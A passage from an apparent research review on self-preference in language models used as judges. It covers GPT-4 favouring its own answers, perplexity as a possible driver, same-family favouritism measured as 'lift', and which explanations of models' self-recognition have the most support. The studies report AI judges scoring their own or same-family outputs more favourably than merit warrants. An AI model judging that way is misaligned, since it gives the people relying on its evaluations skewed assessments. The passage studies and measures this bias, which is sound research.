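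They measure self-preference as how often the judge agrees with people who preferred its own answer, minus how often it agrees with people who preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second, a difference of 52 percentage points.

That difference may overstate the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of these pairs, so even an unbiased judge that expected GPT-4's kind of answer to be better would disagree with them mostly on the remaining pairs. Checking this would require other judges' verdicts on the same pairs.

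Nobody told the judges who had written the answers. Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each answer for six open models. Four of these models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and their preference was about as strong when the judge had written one of the answers as when it hadn't. Since a model's own text usually has lower perplexity for that model, a preference for low-perplexity text would produce self-preference even if the judge didn't recognise its own writing. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the most biased judge, and the correlation doesn't prove that perplexity caused the choices.

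Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, looked at preferences for models from the same family. Their judges came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families and compared answers to 194 prompts. No judge assessed its own answers. The researchers measured how much more support a family's answers got from the judge in that family than from the other three:

$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \ne f} P(j,f)$$

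Here $P(j,f)$ is the share of comparisons in which judge $j$ favours family $f$'s answer, with ties counted as half. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers 62.0% of the time and the other judges favoured them 54.4% of the time, a lift of 7.6 points. Because every judge assesses the same answers, better answers alone can't explain Qwen's lift. Across the four families, the lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

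Answers from the judge's own family were also more predictable to it, with an average surprise of 0.69 nats per token compared with 1.38 for other families. After controls for quality, length and style, the judge's odds of supporting an answer were about 35% higher if the answer came from its own family. Controlling for predictability as well reduced the figure to about 12%, which was still statistically significant. The researchers don't treat this as proof that predictability causes the preference, since predictable text might also be better in ways the controls missed.

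Awuni and colleagues cite earlier work that also found same-family preference when judges score answers against a rubric. The preference that remains after accounting for predictability could come from recognising the family's style, from shared standards for a good answer, or from the researchers measuring predictability only on the first 400 characters.

Perplexity may also affect claims of authorship indirectly, through a preference for familiar text. If a model judges predictable text to be better and claims to have written the text it judges better, it will tend to claim text with low perplexity, but the effect weakens at each step. If low perplexity has a correlation of 0.4 with judged quality, judged quality has a correlation of 0.4 with claims, and there is no other connection, then low perplexity has a correlation of only 0.16 with claims.

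### Which explanations have the most support

The explanation with the strongest support is that models judge quality instead of authorship. Davidson and colleagues found signs of this with security questions, and St. Amand and colleagues found it across four kinds of text. It also accounts for models falling below chance against stronger authors, which a simple lack of ability wouldn't explain. However, differences in ratings leave most of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

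Missing labels are the next best-supported explanation, because accuracy often rises sharply in experiments that supply labels. Training also made a model claim another model's style as its own, which suggests that untrained models don't firmly associate a particular style with themselves. It is unclear how many labeled examples a model would need to match a classifier trained on the same examples.

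When a model gives one answer to almost everything, its answering policy clearly explains its score. Answering policies matter less for models that use both answers and for comparisons between texts.

The evidence for generic self-knowledge is more indirect. It is consistent with models favouring famous names and recognising assistant-like writing, but the main study supporting it measured behaviour other than writing. There is good evidence that familiarity influences models' preferences, but weaker evidence that it influences their claims of authorship.

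Experiments directly support the idea that stated and implicit recognition use separate routes, but only for text inserted into one Llama model's replies. G.'s likelihood-ratio account has the least support, since its evidence also comes from one model and it has no reference for the default assistant.
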